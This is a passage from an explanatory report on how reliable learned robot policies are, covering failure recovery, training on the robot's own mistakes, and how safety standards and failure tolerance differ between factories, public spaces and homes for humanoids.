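Finding the cause of a failure before trying to recover can matter even more. Tang and colleagues' system keeps a record of where every object should be and what each action should change. After a failure, it compares these predictions with the sensor readings to distinguish, for example, a dropped part from a collision. In tests with failures chosen by the researchers, it recovered 95% of the time, against less than 5% for systems that had a memory but no such diagnosis. At those rates, the robot with 28.5 detected mistakes an hour would stop 1.4 times an hour instead of 27. A factory, however, will also produce failures that the researchers didn't think of.

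*Zetta ζ* (2026) describes a system that raises success rates without changing the robot's policy. The system reviews failed attempts and builds a collection of checks, each paired with a recovery routine. Average success rose from 31.0% to 92.5% on one set of simulated tasks and from 38.0% to 89.0% on another. Some of the routines also worked on new tasks because they rely on general physical quantities such as alignment and contact. Even at 92.5% success, a robot performing 600 operations an hour would still fail 45 times an hour.

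Some mistakes have no remedy. Ultra Robotics, a Brooklyn startup, tested a parcel-sorting robot for a couple of weeks without a problem. At the customer's site, the robot's suction gripper tore the shipping label off the first package, Ultra's technology chief, Oliver Ortlieb, told a panel covered by Manufacturing Dive. The test boxes had carried their labels for weeks, while the customer's were fresh and hadn't yet stuck firmly. For an error like this, *r* is zero, and a retry might make things worse.

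*Physical AI* recommends checking everything before an irreversible step, and limiting the force, time and number of attempts in any recovery. It also recommends looking at the scene again after a restart. For example, if a laboratory robot adds a liquid but loses the message confirming it, repeating the command would double the dose.

### Keeping hard cases away from the robot

Failures can cluster in certain starting positions, as they do on certain items. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that succeeded 86% of the time, with 95% of its failures coming from 25% of the starting positions. That works out to a failure rate of about 53% from those positions and 0.9% from the rest. If a guide rail or a better feeder kept objects out of those positions, the same policy would succeed about 99.1% of the time. At 600 operations an hour, it would fail about every 11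 minutes instead of every 43 seconds.

In two of the real tasks in *Mulligan*, the hardest positions were those where the object lay close to the robot's base, with the pen or the handle of the nut pointing towards the robot. A cheap fixture could keep objects out of these positions, and it might be a better investment than months of training.

A plant that can't control how objects arrive can let the robot skip the difficult ones. When a Brightpick robot stops trying to pick an item, it can carry the whole bin to a station where a person picks the item by hand, so nobody has to walk to a stopped robot. How well this works depends on how reliably the robot recognises a difficult item.

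Engineers can also script every step that doesn't vary, as Neuromeka did, so that the learned policy has fewer chances to fail.

### Remote help and later inspection

Remote helpers shorten stops but don't reduce mistakes. Ortlieb expects robots to take a long time to reach even 99.9% reliability, and told the same panel that they must therefore "recover gracefully". One of Ultra's first robots shipped without a keyboard, video and mouse connection, so the company had to ask the customer to do certain resets. All of Ultra's robots now have that connection.

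In an account published by Physical Intelligence (2026), Ultra, which uses the company's robot policies, wrote that a robot packed customers' orders for a full shift at "96.4% autonomy", with a remote team stepping in when needed. If that is a share of time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift, which could be 17 interventions of a minute each or 170 of six seconds. If it is a share of orders, about one order in 28 needed help.

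Weave, whose robots fold laundry for a San Francisco laundromat, reported that runs of missed grasps fell by 42% and remote interventions per load by 50% when Physical Intelligence included Weave's data in the policy's initial training. The two fell by similar amounts, so the drop in interventions probably came mostly from fewer mistakes rather than better recovery.

Inspection later in the line can catch errors the robot misses. If a scale or camera catches nine in ten of the 1.5 undetected errors an hour, one gets past both checks every 6 hours 40 minutes. This assumes the inspection has different weaknesses from the robot. A second camera might miss the same transparent bags that the robot at Siemens had trouble with, whereas a scale would register the extra weight.

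### Training on the robot's own mistakes

A robot that makes fewer mistakes has less to recover from. Physical Intelligence writes in *π∗0.6* (2025) that a policy trained only on human demonstrations can easily succeed half of the time but rarely every time, because small errors lead it into situations the demonstrations didn't cover. Training the policy to copy its own past behaviour wouldn't help, because it would learn to repeat its errors.

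The company's method, called Recap, begins with demonstrations. The robot then practises, sometimes alone and sometimes with an expert who takes control when it goes wrong. People label each attempt as a success or a failure. A second model, called the value function, learns from these labels to predict how far the robot is from finishing, with a large penalty for attempts that end in failure.

The value function helps identify which action caused a failure. A robot making espresso may pick up the filter holder at a bad angle and fail only later, when it tries to lock the holder into the machine. An action's "advantage" is roughly the change in value it causes, so the bad grasp gets a low advantage even though nothing has visibly failed yet. Recap labels an action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise, but labels all human corrections positive. The policy trains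 on every action together with its label. When the robot is working, the software prompts the policy for positive actions only.

*π∗0.6* (2025) tested the method on espresso, laundry and cardboard boxes. Success rates ended above 90% on everything except the most varied laundry. On that laundry and on espresso, practice roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the number of successes per hour. The company claims on its web page that the success rate for espresso also more than doubled. This contradicts the paper, because a rate that doubled to over 90% must have started below 50%, and failures would then have fallen about fivefold rather than by half. Amin (2026), the conference version, also reports that failures roughly halved on some of the hardest tasks.

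The robot practiced on boxes in two rounds, each with 600 attempts alone and 360 with an expert ready to step in. It also practiced to correct a specific fault, which was folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds totaling 1,200 attempts, with no human corrections, it folded the shirt properly 97% of the time. Human corrections work best for large mistakes. According to the paper, they disrupt the task, vary in quality and can't teach finer points such as speed.

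Physical Intelligence also showed the robot making espresso from 5:30 in the morning to 11:30 at night, and assembling 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. These runs don't imply a very low error rate. If a robot makes a drink every 200 seconds (the time limit in the tests), a 90% success rate means one failed drink about every 33 minutes. At the same success rate, a robot assembling 59 boxes would fail on about six of them on average.

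Such a robot can keep going partly because some of the failures counted against it don't interrupt its work. In the box tests, most failures happened because the robot ran out of time, and a box that takes eleven minutes instead of ten counts as a failure. The robot also corrected some errors itself, for example by putting back extra sheets of cardboard that had stuck together. A long run without interruption is therefore good evidence that the robot can recover from mistakes, but not a good measure of how many it made.

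The successor, described in Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), is a single general policy that learned from the recorded practice of the specialised policies. It matched their success rates on all the tasks and was sometimes faster. This makes reliability easier to transfer from one policy to another, but doesn't raise it towards 99.9%.

Larger groups of robots have gone further by pooling their experience. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) reports that one policy, trained on 16 two-armed robots, averaged 95% success across eight tasks. Some of the tasks last three to five minutes. At 95% success, a robot repeating them would fail, on average, once every 60 to 100 minutes.

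*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tested human corrections and independent practice on five tasks, using up to 96 robots. Corrections raised average success from 36.3% to 81.0%, and independent practice then raised it to 97.3% with no further human demonstrations or corrections. On phone packaging, practice with all 96 robots raised success from 79.2% to 98.3%. The final policies beat people steering the same robots by an average of 16.7 percentage points, though people working with their own hands would be a tougher comparison. At 600 operations an hour, a 97.3% success rate would still mean a failure every 3 minutes 42 seconds on average, so these robots would need to detect failures and recover from them reliably.

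Retraining can hide a mechanical problem. *Physical AI* warns that if engineers retrain a policy after every failure, it may learn to compensate for a loose camera. It would be better to tighten and recalibrate the camera.

### The team's success rate and the robot's own

A robot with a human helper can look reliable long before it is reliable on its own. In *Mulligan*, the robot put a pen into a holder with about 1 mm of clearance, placed a nut on a peg, and pressed a rope into two clips. An operator watched every training attempt and took over when the robot went wrong. Together they completed 98% of 1,009 attempts. Ankile and colleagues also tested the robot without help, 50 times on each task.

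| Task | Robot alone, ordinary training | Robot alone, *Mulligan* |
|---|---|---|
| Pen into holder | 42% | 76% |
| Nut onto peg | 62% | 72% |
| Rope into two clips | 18% | 34% |

The ordinary training used random starting positions. *Mulligan* spends part of each round on positions where the robot has just failed, and the rest on those it has explored least. If the robot makes a large error, such as dropping the object, the operator first rescues the attempt, then resets the scene and demonstrates the whole task from the same start. The robot learns from the rescue how to pick up a dropped object, and from the demonstration how to avoid dropping it. A value function trained on successes and failures also helps the final policy choose between possible movements. The final gain is clear for the pen but could be due to chance for the nut, where 50 trials are too few to reliably distinguish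 62% from 72%. Across all rounds, choosing training attempts this way improved all three tasks.

The team's success rate barely reflects this difference. With ordinary training, the operator and the less capable robot also completed 98% of their attempts. If an operator rescues 95% of failures, a robot that succeeds 34% of the time on its own gives a team rate of 96.7%, and one that succeeds 76% of the time gives 98.8%. The team's rate rises by about two points, while the share of attempts that need help falls from 66% to 24%.

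On the rope task, the robot and its operator together completed about 97% of attempts, but the operator was in control for 36% to 44% of the time, depending on the round. Some of that help was probably unnecessary, because operators step in before a mistake becomes irreversible and sometimes interrupt attempts that would have succeeded. Operators couldn't rescue an attempt once an object had been knocked off the table.

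The operator was also responsible for detecting failures. One person looking after many robots can't watch each of them all day, so the robots must detect their own failures and alert the operator.

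## Why is the standard different when untrained people are nearby?

A robot that makes 600 picks an hour with 99.99% success fails about once every 16 hours 40 minutes, a rate many warehouse managers would be happy with. If the switch that stops the arm when someone opens the gate failed that often, the arm would be too dangerous to approach. A typical safety requirement for that switch and its circuits allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, or 114 years of continuous running.

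How often a robot fails at its task is a poor guide to how often it could hurt someone. A robot behind a fence can drop half of what it picks up without endangering anyone, while one in a living room can fold every towel perfectly and still knock over a child. Failed tasks also mostly affect the owner, who chose to buy the robot, but an injury can happen to a visitor who had no say in that choice.

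### Dangerous failures per hour

ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine control systems, sets reliability levels for protective functions, the parts of the control system that keep people from harm. One such function cuts power to the motors when a gate opens. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to protect people. For example, if the contacts of a relay weld together, the motors stay powered when the gate opens, and nobody notices the fault until then. If the relay cuts the power for no reason, the failure is safe, but it still counts as a stop.

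| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average running time between them |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 114 to 1,141 years |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,141 to 11,408 years |

Under ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, the most critical protective functions typically have to reach level d, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE. Level d limits how often dangerous failures may occur. A picking robot that had to meet the same limit for missed items could miss at most one pick in 600 million.

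A dangerous failure can cause an injury only if someone relies on the protection before the fault is found. But the rate applies to one function on one robot, so failures are more frequent across a large fleet. If 100,000 home robots each ran for two hours a day at the upper limit of level d, one of them would have a dangerous failure about every five days.

Designers choose the level by asking how badly the machine could hurt someone, how often people are exposed to it, and whether they could get out of the way. For injuries that are normally irreversible, the answers lead to these levels:

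| Exposure | The person can avoid harm under some conditions | The person can hardly avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| Seldom or brief | c | d |
| Frequent or long | d | e |

Untrained people usually belong in the right-hand column. A worker who knows which way the arm swings can step back, but a toddler, or a guest who doesn't know the machine moves, can't. If exposure is frequent, this raises the required level from d to e and makes the permitted failure rate ten times lower. The alternative is to make the robot so light, slow and weak that it can cause only slight injuries, for which the required levels run from a to c.

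### Why engineers calculate these rates

By the rule of three, showing that a robot has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours would take three million hours without one. That is 342 years of nonstop running for one robot, or about four months for a thousand. Ordinary running also wouldn't reveal the failures, because a welded relay looks like a working one until somebody tests it.

Engineers instead build the rate up from the reliability of the parts and the way they are connected. Suppose a sensor, some logic and a relay form one channel that fails dangerously once in 30 years on average. That is 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, or level b. The engineer adds a second channel that can also cut the power, and a daily self-test that catches 90% of the faults in either. Now both channels must be faulty before anyone loses protection. With invented but plausible figures for the rest,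 the calculation looks like this:

| How both channels come to be faulty | Rate per hour |
|---|---|
| Unrelated faults occur between one daily test and the next | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One cause, such as a power surge, disables both (2% of faults) | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| A fault that the test misses stays in one channel until the other fails (20-year life) | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Total | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

The total is about one dangerous failure in 350 years, which is well inside level d, even though the parts reach only level b on their own. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from hidden faults and from failures with a shared cause. This is why a guide from DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, covers self-tests, shared causes and software errors as well as component reliability. ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems* (2026) gives more exact formulas for designs with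 one or two channels, using models of how a system moves between working and faulty states.

A learned policy doesn't fit into this calculation. Its mistakes depend on the camera images it receives, so no table of component data gives their rate. Running a second copy of the same policy would add almost no protection, because it would make the same mistake at the same moment. Each retraining would also cast doubt on earlier test results.

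Engineers therefore usually don't rely on the policy to protect people. The policy chooses the movements, and a simpler system with its own sensors limits speed or force and stops the robot if someone comes too close. A robot that fails a third of its tasks can then still meet a strict safety requirement.

The arrangement protects people only from dangers that the simpler system can detect. A laser scanner can stop a robot that is about to hit someone, but it can't detect that the mug in the gripper holds boiling water, or that the robot has just left a knife within a child's reach. Carmakers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for this kind of failure, in which a system works as built but causes harm because it isn't good enough for the situation. Prather and Keller conclude that humanoids need a similar analysis.

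### Fences, trained workers and living rooms

| | Fenced cell | Space shared with trained workers | Public place or home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who comes near | Technicians and attendants, through a gate | Employees who know the robot | Anyone, including children and pets |
| What protects them | The fence, and a switch on the gate | The robot's distance, speed or force limits, plus training | The robot's design and its protective functions |
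| Who deals with a stop | A technician or attendant | A trained colleague | Whoever is in, or nobody |

A fence makes a robot's behaviour nearly irrelevant to safety, except when someone goes inside to clear a fault. Some of the best-known autonomous robots are kept apart from people in this way. Salvador reports that BMW put up additional barriers and partitions for Figure's humanoid at Spartanburg, and Epoch AI notes that Amazon's Vulcan operates in a zone without people. These robots' long hours of factory work are therefore very weak evidence that they would be safe beside a person.

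When workers share the robot's space, the limits have to come from the robot and the equipment around it. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes the rules for this collaborative work, which used to be in a separate document, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). A member of the standard's committee explains in ELE Times that the group avoids the word "cobot" because "collaborative" describes the application rather than the robot. Any robot can work near people with the right external equipment, such as a laser scanner, but an arm that is harmless with a foam block in its gripper can injure someone when it holds a screwdriver.

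Training teaches workers where the robot will go, what its warning lights mean and why they shouldn't lean into its path to pick up a dropped part. Controlled access also lets the designer know roughly who will be there. The contact limits for collaborative robots, for example, draw on pain tests with healthy adults, which is reasonable for a factory. Those limits may not suit a public place, where a child's head may be at the height of an adult's hip and an old person's bones may break under a force that a fit worker would barely notice.

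A supervisor can see trouble coming and press the stop button. Homes mostly lack one, and remote help is only a partial substitute. Salvador reports that buyers of 1X's NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for the home, can schedule remote expert supervision for difficult tasks. An operator watching through the robot's cameras may notice that it is about to put a wool jumper in a hot wash. But the operator may be too slow to stop a fall, which takes about a second, because they have to see it, react and send a command over an internet connection that may drop out.

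In public places, robot makers can't assume that people are paying attention. Prather and Keller describe a technical report, ISO 4448-1, on robots in pedestrian areas, which introduces a minimum "shy distance" from "inattentive, uninvolved, unprotected, and untrained bystanders". Workplace standards for mobile robots normally have the designer calculate how much room the robot needs to stop. A fixed extra distance is cruder, but it also allows for someone stepping backwards while looking at a phone.

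### Why a walking robot can't simply switch off

An arm bolted to the floor has an easy answer to almost any emergency. It cuts the power, the brakes lock the joints, and the arm stays where it is. (Someone may still be trapped under it, so this isn't perfect.)

A two-legged robot needs power and working control software to stay upright. Prather and Keller point out that a humanoid may topple even with the power off and every joint braked. To stop safely, it may have to take another step, swing an arm for balance or lower itself to the ground, and any of these movements could hit somebody. Safety standards commonly require that a stop create no new hazard, which is hard to guarantee with a humanoid.

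The protective function now includes the balance controller, with its sensors, its model of the robot's body and its motion planning. Engineers prefer to keep such complicated software out of protective functions. Prather and Keller also argue that failures per hour is a poor measure of falls, because a fall depends on what the robot is doing and on the floor, and can happen when no part has failed. They suggest measuring how often the robot keeps its balance, but no standard test for this exists.

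How often a robot falls depends on how often it stumbles and how reliably it recovers. If it has to recover from one stumble or bump an hour and succeeds 99.9% of the time, it falls about once every 1,000 hours. To fall less than once in a million hours, it would have to fail fewer than one recovery in a million.

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. He explains that when the robot starts to lose its balance, it pumps energy into its legs to stay upright. If the recovery works, the feet push that energy into the ground within a few hundred milliseconds. If it fails, the heavy metal legs move fast through the air and can badly injure anyone they hit. Brooks doesn't expect these robots to be certified for spaces shared with people until someone invents a much safer way for them to walk.

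Small humanoids that seem safe in videos are a poor guide to the safety of larger ones, because a robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass. Brooks concludes that it needs eight times the energy. A fall releases sixteen times the energy, because the weight also drops twice as far. The average current humanoid is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, according to Prather and Keller. If its centre of mass drops 80 cm, the fall releases about 500 joules, as much as a 10 kg sack dropped from five metres.

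A reader of the blog asked why the robot couldn't cut power to its motors as soon as it detected that it was falling. Brooks replied that the limbs would already be moving fast and the robot would still fall on anyone beside it.

Another reply apparently came from Agility Robotics, which makes the walking robot Digit. It said that separating robots from people in a work cell is accepted practice throughout robotics, so humanoids are no exception in the short term. It also called 24 months a conservative timeline for a robot that could safely work outside its cell in industry. Brooks, who was once too close to a Digit when it fell, answered that all timelines are conservative "until they are not".

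Brooks's company builds wheeled robots and Agility sells walking ones, so both have an interest in the answer. They hardly disagree about the present, because the reply's defense of humanoids depends on keeping them in a cell. Its timeline doesn't apply to homes either. The physics supports Brooks on how much damage a fall can do, but neither side says how often falls happen.

Makers can also reduce the harm from a fall. Prather and Keller found hard shells of metal, carbon fibre or plastic on every humanoid they examined except those of 1X and Clone. A softer cover spreads the force of a blow, although a soft 30 kg robot could still pin a small child. Wheels help if the base is wide enough to keep the robot upright without power, but some wheeled robots balance actively and will topple just as walking robots do.

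### The rules in December 2026

| Document | What it covers | Main requirements | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots, including those sharing space with workers | Risk assessment, safe design and reliable protective functions | Published in February 2025 |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots | Safe design, protective measures and information for users | Current edition |
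| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots in homes and businesses | The same approach, with new rules on cybersecurity and on robots that use lifts | Final draft, not yet published |
| UL 3300 | Service, education and entertainment robots in North America | Protection against hazards such as fire, electric shock and moving parts | Published |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in workplaces closed to the general public | Still under negotiation | Committee draft |
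| Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | Machinery sold in the European Union | Legally binding health and safety requirements | Applies from 20 January 2027 |

None of these documents fully covers a humanoid for the home. The draft of ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is the one written for machines that need active control to stay upright, but it excludes household use and refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. The current ISO 13482 requires only that designers minimise instability, and Prather and Keller note that it relies on wheelchair standards for tests.

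Even for factories, the standard for balancing robots is not due until about the middle of 2028. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*. ISO's original proposal for the standard already described these robots as in use, and Salvador reports that 1X planned its first US deliveries for 2026. Prather and Keller, however, consider an accepted safety standard necessary before humanoids work around the public.

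ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014) covers mobile servants, physical assistants and machines that carry people. The draft of its successor, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), drops the rules on carrying people, adds professional services and treats physical contact with people as a normal part of the job. It would apply to a robot even if only one of its intended uses fell within the scope, so a maker couldn't avoid it by selling the same humanoid to factories. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025 and still lists the standard as "not published".

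Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at a South Korean institute, objects in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that the revision has no limits, test methods or means of enforcement to deal with the complexities of people and robots working together. Taken literally, this goes too far. The 2024 draft has a binding annex on how reliable protective functions must be, and it gives examples of how to evaluate braking distance. Enforcement is up to governments, since ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. Lee's criticism is stronger for hazards that depend on how people behave, such as a grandparent leaning on a robot that wasn't built to support a person.

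EU law sets general requirements, and a manufacturer that follows a standard listed in the EU's official journal can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Regulation 2023/1230, which replaces a 2006 directive, requires an independent body to assess any machine-learning system with "self-evolving behaviour" that performs a safety function. A policy that only chooses how to fold a towel would fall outside this rule, which gives makers another reason to keep learned software out of safety functions. It is less clear whether a balance controller that learned in the factory and no longer changes counts as self-evolving.

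China may go further by making its rules for humanoids mandatory. 周 and 张 (2026) report for Xinhua, in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, that the industry ministry announced plans on 2 December 2026 for nine compulsory national standards, with comments open from 3 to 9 December. The topics include mechanical safety, electrical safety and ethics. The ethics standard would require a robot to get its user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact. These are proposals to write standards, so no permitted failure rates exist yet.

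### What will a household put up with?

Epoch AI argues that range and robustness matter more in a home than speed or reliability on any one task. Factories can arrange the work around the robot, but homes change as families buy new pans and move the furniture. It estimates that a robot able to do laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability would have a large market, even at a price of around $20,000.

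A 90% success rate would be far too low for a warehouse, but a home robot does far fewer operations. With that rate and ten chores a day, it would fail about once a day. A warehouse robot that makes 600 picks an hour with 99.9% success fails about five times in an eight-hour shift. Some failures at home also do little harm, such as leaving a heap of towels unfolded.

The opposite view is that households will tolerate fewer failures than factories do, because they have no attendant and never wanted to employ one. A reader of Brooks's blog has a small wheeled robot that needs rescuing almost every week, and the reader sees no case for a humanoid at home. This is one person's experience, but a family with a single robot does have to maintain it themselves. Someone who drags a stuck humanoid out of a doorway is doing a technician's job without the training, and may not know how to turn the power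 off.

The two views conflict much less once the failures are separated. The limits in this table are invented, for a household that gives its robot ten chores a day:

| What goes wrong | Limit the household accepts | Share of chores that must avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| A chore is left unfinished | Once a day | 90% |
| Someone has to free the robot | Once a month | 99.7% |
| The robot breaks something valuable | Once in two years | 99.99% |
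| The robot starts a fire or a flood | Once in 1,000 years | 99.99997% |

Epoch AI's 90% figure refers to the first row. People who say a home robot must almost never fail are probably thinking of the other three rows, or of injuries. Epoch AI makes an exception for cooking, where mistakes are hard to undo and the worst are dangerous.

Figure's test in 30 homes shows that current robots are far from even the easiest of these limits. In September 2026 the company sent its humanoids into rented houses in the San Francisco Bay Area to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. The robots had learned these chores elsewhere, and Figure had collected no data in these homes. They succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A version without pretraining on Figure's recordings of human behaviour succeeded 9% of the time.

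Tidying the living room counted as a success only if all 13 to 15 toys were in the basket, and a single human intervention for safety made a trial a failure, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. If tidying succeeded as often as the average chore and the robot's mistakes were independent, it put away each toy about 96% of the time. The 95% interval for the overall success rate is 52% to 61%. The real uncertainty is wider, because there were about 14 trials in each home and one cramped bedroom could make several of them fail.

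A 56% success rate is real progress in the range of homes where a robot can work, since the main obstacle has been getting one to work at all in an unfamiliar house. But it is far too low for everyday use. A family that asked for all three chores every day would find an average of 1.3 undone. Salvador also judges the rate insufficient for routine housework.

The success rate doesn't show how often the robot might cause harm, because it counts a crooked duvet and an emergency stop as the same failure. The trials also had people on hand to intervene, and an ordinary household would not. Even if nobody had needed to step in during all 420 trials, the result would show only that fewer than about one chore in 140 needs a safety intervention. At three chores a day, that could still mean an intervention every seven weeks.

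A robot that does more tasks can also cause more kinds of harm. One that only folds towels can be small and weak, and it never has to go near the stove. If it also cooks, irons and helps someone out of the bath, its maker has to consider hot oil, a forgotten iron and a fall onto a wet floor, in kitchens and bathrooms that nobody at the company has seen.
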